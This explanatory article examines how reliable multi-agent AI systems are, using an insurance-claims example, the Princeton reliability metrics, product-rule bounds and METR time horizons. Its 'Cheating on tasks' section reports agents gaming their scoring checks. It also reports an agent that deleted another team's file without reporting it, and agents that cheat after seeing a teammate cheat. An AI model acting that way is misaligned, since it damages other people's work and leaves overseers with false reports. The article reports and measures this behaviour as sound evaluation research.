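# Predictability and reliability of sub-agents in composed AI systems

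## What composed agent systems are and what testing their parts can show

A composed agent system consists of two or more AI agents, connected so that the output of some becomes the input of others. Developers build such systems for work that is too long or too varied for one agent, and companies already use them for scientific searches and insurance claims. The system's reliability depends on how well each agent does its own job, what passes between the agents, whether they fail on the same tasks, and the rule for combining their results. Testing one agent usually costs less than testing the whole system, so it helps to know how much single-agent tests can show about the whole.

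### Agents, sub-agents and handoffs

An agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out a task. The model produces a next step, such as a web search or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls beforehand. The distinction matters less for reliability than it seems, because an error can spread through a workflow much as it spreads from agent to agent.

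A sub-agent does one part of a larger task and returns its result to another agent or program. Passing a result from one agent to the next is called a handoff. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common arrangement, in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, plans internet research and writes instructions for several sub-agents, typically three to five. Each sub-agent searches separately and sends back a summary of its findings. The lead agent compiles its answer from these summaries, so if a sub-agent leaves out something important, the handoff may not show that it is missing.

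These systems can be large. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that its Claude agents had found an unfamiliar group of enzymes with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, the agents had one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 949 agent sessions and ran for 21.5 hours without human input. People received 19 reports at the end, but nobody had watched the many handoffs between agents that produced them.

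### An insurance claim in four steps

A smaller system is easier to reason about. Suppose an insurer pays claims for food that spoils during power cuts, and uses four agents to do it:

- The reading agent extracts the customer's name, the date and the amount of the loss from the claim form.
- The policy agent looks up what the customer's policy covers.
- The calculation agent works out the sum due.
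- The payment agent sends the money.

A customer claims $400. The policy covers spoiled food, less an excess of $100 that the customer bears, so the correct payment is $300.

The insurer Allianz uses a similar system. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that handle food-spoilage claims in Australia, including a planner, a coverage agent, a weather agent that confirms there was a storm, and an audit agent that reviews the process. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one.

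The insurer could connect its four agents in more than one way. The simplest is a chain, in which each agent passes its result to the next. If the payment is right only when all four agents do their jobs, the chain is a series system, meaning that it succeeds only if every part succeeds. For example, if the reading agent misreads $400 as $4,000, the customer receives $3,900 even if the other three agents make no mistakes. Not every chain is strictly a series system, though. If the reading agent gets the date wrong by a day but the policy covers both days, the customer still receives the right sum.

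The insurer might instead give the same form to three reading agents and accept any amount that at least two of them report. This makes the reading step a redundant system, in which several agents do the same job so that the step can succeed even if one of them fails. The redundancy protects only the reading step, so a mistake by the single policy agent still carries through to the payment. The voting software can also fail.

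A third option is to add an orchestrator that uses the four agents as workers. The orchestrator receives the claim, chooses which worker to call and writes the worker's instructions. Unlike a fixed chain, it can send an odd claim back to the policy agent for a second look. But its instructions can also cause failures. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave its sub-agents a brief instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage". One looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each had followed a possible reading of a vague request, so it would be odd to blame the sub-agents. Reid and colleagues point out that workers generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides the work poorly, that affects everything they produce.

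### Success against a stated requirement

Reliability is the probability that an agent or system meets its stated requirement on a task drawn from its intended use. The probability is meaningless without that requirement. The insurer might require that the customer receive the amount due under the policy exactly once, in the right account, within a day. Paying $3,900 instead of the correct $300 would then be a failure, as would paying the $300 twice.

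It is less obvious whether the system has failed when it cannot read a form and passes it to an employee. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as reliable behaviour, because the system detected that it lacked support for a conclusion and did not invent one. An insurer that bought the system to save staff time may disagree. Either choice is defensible, but the insurer has to decide before the test whether to count such cases as failures, or the failure rate will depend on who does the counting.

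Whether the DNA search succeeded depends on what it was required to do. If it was required to produce leads worth an afternoon of a biologist's time, someone could count how many of the 19 reports qualify. If it was required to find an enzyme system and establish what it does, the best-known result falls short, since its function is still unknown. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement drew controversy within about two weeks. Any success rate for the search would have to be based on a requirement that the people in the dispute could accept.

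Each agent needs its own requirement, and the requirements have to fit together. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant. A retrieval tool fetches a procedure that has since been replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, yet no single component seems to have failed. The same can happen to the insurer. Suppose the policy agent's task is to return the terms in force today, and the calculation agent's task is to apply the terms it receives. If the power cut was on Sunday and the customer's terms changed on Monday, both agents would pass their own tests on this claim, but the payment would be wrong. Engineers try to prevent such mismatches with contracts, which state what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output.

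The phrase "drawn from its intended use" also matters, because an agent's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Suppose the reading agent misreads 5% of typed forms and 30% of handwritten ones. If 80% of claims are typed, it fails on 10% of claims overall (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). A test set with equal numbers of each would give 17.5%. Both figures are correct, but only the 10% describes what the insurer will see. A system's operational profile is the mix of tasks it receives in use, with their frequencies.

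### Marginal and joint failure

Now suppose the insurer has two agents, A and B, read every form, and an employee decides whenever they disagree. If the employee is always right, a wrong amount can get through only when both agents misread the form. Over 1,000 claims in the normal mix, A misreads 100 forms and B misreads 50. Their marginal failure rates, which measure how often each agent fails regardless of whether the other does, are 10% and 5%.

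| First pair | B correct | B misreads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| A misreads | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The cell where both agents misread the form contains the five joint failures. Another pair of agents could have exactly the same totals.

| Second pair | B correct | B misreads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| A misreads | 60 | 40 | 100 |
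| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

In this pair, both agents fail on the same 40 forms, eight times as many as in the other pair. A developer who tested the agents separately would have seen only each agent's total and could not have told the pairs apart.

The joint failure rate is the rate at which A fails, multiplied by the rate at which B fails *on the forms where A has failed*:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

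In the first pair, B misreads 5 of the 100 forms that A misreads. That is 5%, the same as B's rate on all forms, so B is no more or less likely to fail when A does. Their failures are therefore independent, and the joint rate is the product of the marginal rates, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 5 claims in 1,000. In the second pair, B misreads 40% of the forms that A misreads, so the joint rate is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. The agents in this pair might fail together because they run on the same model or because neither can read the same bad handwriting.

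The totals do limit how often the two agents can fail together. They cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, so with these rates the joint failures must lie between 0 and 50 in 1,000. In general, if the marginal failure rates are *a* and *b*, the joint rate is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Component tests are enough to establish that range, but finding where a real pair lies within it requires running both agents on the same tasks and recording the results together.

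The second pair lets through eight times as many errors as the first, but a manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose it. Its agents disagree on only 70 forms in 1,000, against 140 for the first pair, so the employee has half as much to do. In a series system, where both agents must succeed, the second pair would be better, with 890 successes against 855, because failures that fall on the same task spoil fewer tasks. Whether shared failure is harmful therefore depends on how the developer has connected the agents.

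Few figures of this kind have been published. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three agents, each built on a different model, that read images of official web pages and listed the hazard codes for a chemical. On the seven substances with two or more codes, the agent built on Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and the one built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that firms can run on their own machines, failed in 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail in about three runs, but they never failed in the same run.

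The data are too thin to show that different models make different mistakes, as Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge. All seven Gemini failures came from one substance, and the 30 Qwen failures came from three others. A single failing substance chosen at random from the seven would miss the other agent's three with probability 4/7, so chance alone would produce no joint failures more often than not. Running the same page ten times shows how much an agent varies on that page, but the experiment has closer to seven observations than seventy for testing whether two agents tend to fail on the same pages.

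### Three questions and two simple answers

For two agents that do the same job without influencing each other, the tables partly show what measurements of each agent imply about the system they form. This is harder to work out for a chain, because an agent tested on clean input may receive a predecessor's mistakes when the system is in use.

Anthropic notes that agents can take quite different valid paths from the same starting point, so a developer evaluating the assembled system often cannot check a run against a list of correct steps.

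The third question is what a developer can truthfully promise before anyone relies on the system, when a failure would be serious and tests are limited. All three questions arise from ordinary faults and variation, without an attacker.

One simple view of testing the parts is that if every agent passes its tests, the developer can combine them with confidence. Another is that only tests of the whole system count. Reid and colleagues give the second view some support when they warn that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", but they also call the failures of single agents an essential baseline for analysing a multi-agent system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when a system of agents is more reliable than its components and when it is less reliable.

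The hazard-code experiment partly counts against both answers. Using the three agents' separate results and assuming independence, Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a majority vote would fail on between 3.6% and 6.2% of tasks. An estimate from the votes' actual outcomes gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, so the component tests provided some information about the system, but both estimates come from the same runs, so comparing them checks the arithmetic more than it tests a prediction. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The one wrong result came when a server error removed one agent's answer, a possibility the calculation didn't include. The voting rule then required the two remaining agents to agree, and one of them had left out a code.

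## Measuring the reliability and predictability of one agent

The usual way to test an agent is to give it a set of tasks and measure its accuracy, the share it completes correctly. Suppose the insurer runs two reading agents several times on each of 100 claim forms, and both turn out to be 80% accurate. The steady agent reads 80 of the forms correctly every time and misreads the other 20 every time. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of reading any form correctly in any run. If the steady agent's 20 failures were all handwritten forms, the insurer could send handwritten forms to an employee. It couldn't do this with the erratic agent, which is equally likely to misread any form.

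In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed twelve metrics for differences that accuracy does not capture.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type of action | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
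| | Trajectory, by order of action | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
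| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

Rabanser and colleagues call all of this "reliability", which is broader than the classical engineering definition, the probability of meeting a stated requirement. They argue that the narrower definition does not yet suit AI agents because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, nobody can list the tasks an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. This is a good argument for a general assistant, but it is weaker for the insurer, which can define a wrong payment and knows what kinds of claims arrive.

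### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)². If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If it succeeds in 3 of 5, the task scores 0.04.

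A task scores 1 whenever all the runs agree, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. An agent's score can also fall as the agent improves. If it goes from never solving a task to solving it in 3 runs out of 5, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. The metric therefore means little without accuracy beside it. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, which covers 12 agents on a benchmark for general assistants, the least accurate agent was right 20.0% of the time and had the highest outcome consistency, 0.72. The most accurate was right 74.7% of the time and scored 0.64.

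Two other figures distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For the erratic agent, if its runs are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For the steady agent, both are 80%. Pass@k is the right figure when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests. Pass^k matters more to the insurer. If five neighbours lose the same food in the same power cut and file identical claims, the erratic agent has only a one-in-three chance of reading all five correctly, and the neighbours may discover any differences in how their claims were handled.

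Using only five runs makes outcome consistency look higher than it is. If an agent has a one-half chance of success in each run, its score should be (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of results, 2 are unanimous and score 1, 10 split four to one and score 0.36, and 20 split three to two and score 0.04. The average score is therefore 0.2.

If an agent's true score is C, its expected score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but its expected score is 0.49 from five runs and 0.37 from fifty. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of runs and the same version of the formula. As of March 2026, Princeton University's *Methodology* still gave an older version, under which any task with mixed results scored zero.

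The remaining consistency metrics compare how an agent works from run to run. Suppose the policy agent finds a customer's policy, opens it, checks the renewal date and reads the exclusions. On a second run, it reads the exclusions before it checks the date. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so they match perfectly on type of action. They score 0.5 on order, because turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits. The customer gets the same payment either way, but an auditor retracing the agent's steps would prefer a fixed order. Variety is an advantage in a brainstorming tool. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers leave out any metric that conflicts with what they want from the agent.

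### Confidence

An agent that fails fairly often may still be safe to use if it warns when it may have failed. To measure this, the tester asks the agent after each task for its confidence c, from 0 to 1, that it succeeded, and records the outcome y as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. If an agent is 80% confident on each of 100 tasks, it should succeed on about 80 of them. The tester sorts the N tasks into ten bins by confidence. In each bin b, which holds n_b tasks, the tester takes the gap between average confidence c̄ and accuracy ȳ, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

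P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The tester pairs every success with every failure and counts the pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Ties count as half:

P_AUROC = (pairs with higher confidence in the success + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

Random confidence gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score takes the squared gap between confidence and outcome on each task, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination:

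P_Brier = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose agents C and D each read ten forms and get eight right.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the eight correct forms | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence on the two misread forms | 80% | 55% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help an employee decide which forms to check. Agent D is overconfident about the forms it misreads, which worsens its calibration, but an employee who reviews every form with a confidence score below 75% would catch both errors.

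D has the better Brier score here, but the score also depends on accuracy. An agent that reads 95% of forms correctly and is 95% confident about each one scores 0.95, slightly more than D, although its confidence doesn't help identify the forms it misread. The Brier score is the only metric Rabanser and colleagues use for the predictability part of their overall score, so that part depends on accuracy, even though they describe their metrics as independent of it.

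### Robustness and the severity of failures

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy after the tester changes something, divided by its accuracy under normal conditions and capped at 1. If the reading agent is 80% accurate with its original instructions and 72% accurate with reworded ones, its prompt robustness is 0.90. The metrics measure only how much accuracy falls, so an agent that is right 20% of the time both before and after the change scores 1.

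The safety metrics cover broken rules, such as paying a claim without checking who the customer is. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. To measure harm severity, a language model rates the worst violation in each task that has one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The harm severity score is 1 minus the average rating. Multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity gives a measure of risk.

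Suppose that in 100 claims each, one payment agent commits seven low-severity violations and another commits three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation. Both have a risk of 0.0175, even though the second may have sent a customer's bank details to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that averaging cannot hide a rare disaster. But their safety score is also an average, so a developer still has to look at the worst cases individually.

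### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent handles an airline's customer service and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Such errors distort measures of predictability as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for nearly every model.

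Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with 20% probability, and changed the format of data and the names in tool interfaces. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output, but often it doesn't because of the way computers add numbers.

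Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

A model's output depends on a vast number of additions, which the chips carry out in parallel. The order of these additions can change with the number of other requests the server is handling and the way the chip schedules its work. A different order can change the results very slightly, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model chooses. Every later token then depends on that choice. For an agent, one different word in a search query may bring back different pages and send the rest of the run in another direction.

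Some of the variation in the study may have a simpler cause, the temperature at which the models ran. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have no temperature setting for users to change, so Rabanser and colleagues ran them on their default settings. For other models, the study may overstate how consistent agents are in practice, because developers sometimes choose a higher temperature than the study used to get better accuracy.

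### What the study found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while the overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The scoring may partly explain the small gains, because an agent that used to always fail a hard task becomes less consistent when it starts to solve it some of the time. Users would still have to deal with that inconsistency.

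Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The cost of running most models was also less predictable on GAIA's harder tasks.

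Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions caused more problems for many models, although the newest ones did somewhat better. One plausible reason is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas an agent that misunderstands a request gets no such warning.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. On open-ended work, the newer agents are more like the insurer's agent C than agent D, because they estimate their overall success rate well but cannot reliably tell which tasks they got wrong. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks their work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be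 a useful assistant when its work is checked, but still be unfit to make payments alone.

The latest models broke rules much less often than earlier ones. The most frequent violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding an incorrect amount.

These results have limits. The τ-bench score comes from 26 tasks, so each task makes up almost 4% of it. The study also used only one scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold can change the results greatly. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a separate ranking by the same group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on the CORE-Bench benchmark with a newer scaffold, though the improvement was partly due to corrected grading errors. Pan and colleagues conclude that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, and that developers should retest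 whatever a new model, prompt or tool affects.

The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which have successors. As of 25 November 2026, Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the summary on the study's online dashboard, still covered only the same 24 months of releases. It is therefore an open question whether the newest agents are more consistent.

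### Would a capable enough agent make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy ensures reliability only if an agent becomes always right. Such an agent is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence. Short of perfection, two agents can be equally accurate while one is steady and the other erratic. The models Rabanser's team tested were far from perfect, and the team expects researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

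How much they can differ depends on the accuracy. At a given accuracy, outcome consistency and pass^5 are lowest when an agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, and highest when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Accuracy | True outcome consistency | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 to 1 | 33% to 80% |
| 95% | 0.81 to 1 | 77% to 95% |
| 99% | 0.96 to 1 | 95% to 99% |

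Measuring consistency separately adds a lot when an agent succeeds 80% of the time, but little at 99%, where a steady agent and an erratic one can't differ much. The objection is therefore partly right, and a developer whose agent does one narrow job very well may be closer to 99% than the models in the study were.

It is much weaker against the other metrics. An agent that reads every form correctly in a test may still fail when the insurer redesigns the form. An accuracy of 99% does not show whether the other 1% of claims are off by a few dollars or paid into the wrong bank account.

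### Cheating on tasks

Accuracy can also mislead because of reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it covers newer models than the Princeton study. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

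*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test runs each variant of a scenario five times and counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A simple check of the free space would have counted that run as a success.

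These rates are averages, with the same weakness as accuracy. An agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, has the same 0.8% average as an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A developer whose task resembles the one bad scenario would face a much higher risk of cheating from the first agent. Difficulty matters too, since *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions of them. It also found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88% without reducing how often agents completed their tasks.

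### Clean inputs and single agents

All of these tests measure one agent working alone, and an agent may behave differently when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, which a low cheating rate in a solo test would not have predicted.

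The inputs are also cleaner than those in a composed system. The Princeton researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning and rearranged data without changing its content. The faults they injected were tool and access failures, such as timeouts and error responses. A sub-agent may instead receive a well-formed but wrong result, like the misread $4,000 on the insurer's claim, and none of the three robustness metrics tests for that.

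## Multiplying the reliability of the parts

A developer who has measured each agent separately usually estimates the reliability of the whole chain by multiplying the agents' success rates. Suppose each of the insurer's four agents succeeds on 95% of claims, and the customer receives the right payment only if all four succeed. The chain's reliability is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, so almost one claim in five goes wrong.

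More generally, a chain of n agents that each have reliability p has reliability

R = pⁿ

If the agents differ, R is the product of their separate reliabilities. People often use the formula to warn about long workflows. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use it to argue that developers should add redundancy rather than rely on better models alone. At 99% reliability per step, a workflow succeeds 90.4% of the time over 10 steps, 36.6% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, calls the same calculation "useful only as intuition", because later agents reuse what earlier ones produce.

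### What the product rule assumes

The rule gives the right answer if five conditions hold:

- Each agent either succeeds or fails, with nothing in between.
- Any single failure spoils the final result.
- The agents' failures are independent.
- Each agent's test inputs resemble the inputs it receives in the chain.
- Handoffs neither lose nor distort anything.

The first condition oversimplifies when an agent can be slightly wrong. Suppose the insurer accepts payments within $5 of the correct sum and allows each agent the same margin in its tests. The reading agent reads $404 instead of $400, and the calculation agent then mistakenly adds another $4. Both agents pass, but the customer receives $308 instead of $300, so the chain fails. To prevent this, the insurer would have to give the agents smaller margins that add up to no more than $5.

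The second condition usually makes the product too low. Some failures do no harm, like a slightly wrong date that doesn't change the payment. Others are caught later, as when the policy agent notices that a $4,000 claim exceeds the policy's limit for food and asks for a second reading. If half of each agent's failures are harmless or repaired, the effective failure rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, and the chain's reliability rises to 0.975⁴ = 0.90. Repairs matter even more in long workflows. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete 36.6% of 100-step workflows without correcting any errors, but 90.5% if it corrected nine out of ten.

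Handoffs make the insurer's chain less reliable. A handoff can drop a field, cut off a long document or turn 3 April into 4 March. If each of the three handoffs works 98% of the time, the chain's reliability falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.98³ = 0.77.

The insurer could check every handoff, but the checker is one more part that can fail. Elina tested software that compares each handoff with fixed rules, using six simulated workflows, including health insurance claims. The software halted a workflow 94 times, and 35 of those halts were false alarms caused by its own defects. When Elina counted them as failed work, four of the six workflows scored worse with checks than without. Elina has since fixed the defects and tried the corrected software on the saved outputs, but not yet in new runs.

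The fourth condition, about test inputs, is harder to correct with arithmetic. If any failure is fatal, the chain's exact reliability is

R = P(agent 1 succeeds) × P(agent 2 succeeds, given that 1 did) × P(agent 3 succeeds, given that 1 and 2 did) × …

The product rule replaces each of these probabilities with a result from a separate test. The formula leaves out what an agent does with a wrong input, since that claim already counts as a failure. But correct inputs can also differ from those in the test. Suppose the insurer tested the policy agent on tidy one-line summaries, but the reading agent writes accurate, rambling ones. If this lowers the policy agent's reliability from 0.95 to 0.85, the chain's reliability falls from 0.81 to 0.73, even with perfect handoffs.

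### Bounds without independence

If the other four conditions hold, the agents' separate success rates limit the chain's reliability even without independence, just as they limited how often two agents could fail together.

Each of the four agents fails on 50 of 1,000 claims. The insurer does worst if they all fail on different claims, which spoils 4 × 50 = 200 claims and leaves 800 correct. It does best if they all fail on the same 50 claims, which leaves 950 correct. The chain's reliability is therefore between 0.80 and 0.95.

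The same reasoning works for any chain. The share of tasks with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the agents' failure rates:

1 − R ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)

Rearranging this gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows because the chain cannot succeed on a task where its least reliable agent fails. Together they are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

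These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Both extremes are possible, so nobody can narrow the range from the separate success rates alone. For four equally reliable agents, the results are:

| Reliability of each agent | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
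| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When the agents are reliable, the product lies close to the lower bound. An insurer that wrongly assumes that four agents, each 0.95 reliable, are independent can overestimate the chain's reliability by at most 1.5 percentage points but underestimate it by as much as 13.5. Independence is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for a short chain of reliable agents.

The bounds are not very informative for weaker agents. Four agents at 0.75 could each fail on a different quarter of the claims and leave none correct. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the lower bound is zero whenever the average reliability of m agents is below 1 − 1/m. Long chains have the same problem even when every agent is good. For twenty agents at 0.95, the range runs from 0 to 0.95.

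Handoffs count as parts too. Adding three handoffs at 0.98 to the insurer's chain lowers the bottom of the range from 0.80 to 0.74.

The bounds hold for any pattern of shared failure, but only if the insurer uses the right success rates. With the rambling summaries, the policy agent's success rate was 0.85 rather than the 0.95 from its test, so the chain's reliability was 0.73, below the supposed minimum of 0.80.

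### When agents succeed on the same tasks

For a chain of two agents, the error in the product rule has an exact form. Let S₁ be 1 if the first agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define S₂ the same way for the second. The averages of S₁ and S₂ are the agents' reliabilities, p₁ and p₂. The product S₁S₂ is 1 only when both agents succeed, so its average, E[S₁S₂], is the chain's reliability, R.

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they tend to rise and fall together. By definition,

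Cov(S₁, S₂) = E[S₁S₂] − E[S₁] × E[S₂] = R − p₁p₂

Therefore

R = p₁p₂ + Cov(S₁, S₂)

If the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, the covariance is positive and the product underestimates how often both succeed. The earlier pair of agents, which often misread the same forms, both succeeded on 890 forms in 1,000, against 855 under independence, so their covariance is 0.890 − 0.855 = 0.035. The rate at which both fail is also 0.035 higher than under independence.

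For longer chains, a developer can apply the result one agent at a time, for example by treating the first three agents as a single part and finding its covariance with the fourth.

Positive covariance can arise simply because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 80% of claims are easy and each of the four agents succeeds on 99% of them. On the remaining 20%, each succeeds 79% of the time. Every agent has an overall reliability of 0.95 (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79). Even if their failures are independent within each group of claims, the chain's reliability is

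0.8 × 0.99⁴ + 0.2 × 0.79⁴ = 0.85

The product rule gives 0.81, because it spreads the failures evenly over all the claims when in fact they cluster on the hard ones.

Sharing a model can have a much stronger effect. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj had one agent hand its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. If two of the insurer's agents each failed on 5% of claims with that much overlap, a chain of the two would succeed 94.7% of the time, compared with the 90.3% found by multiplying their success rates. Some of the overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes. But the overlap shrank when the second agent used a different model, so the shared model probably explains part of it.

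Negative covariance is also possible. The reading agent might fail more often on handwritten forms from households, while the policy agent fails more often on complicated business policies, whose holders usually type their claims. The product would then be too high, though with four agents at 0.95 the error could not exceed 1.5 points.

### Long tasks and the constant failure rate

The product rule may also apply within a single agent, because a long task is a chain of steps. The best-known data on this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It hires professionals to do software tasks, times them, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person.

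METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Task length is the time a human takes to do the task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months.

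Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

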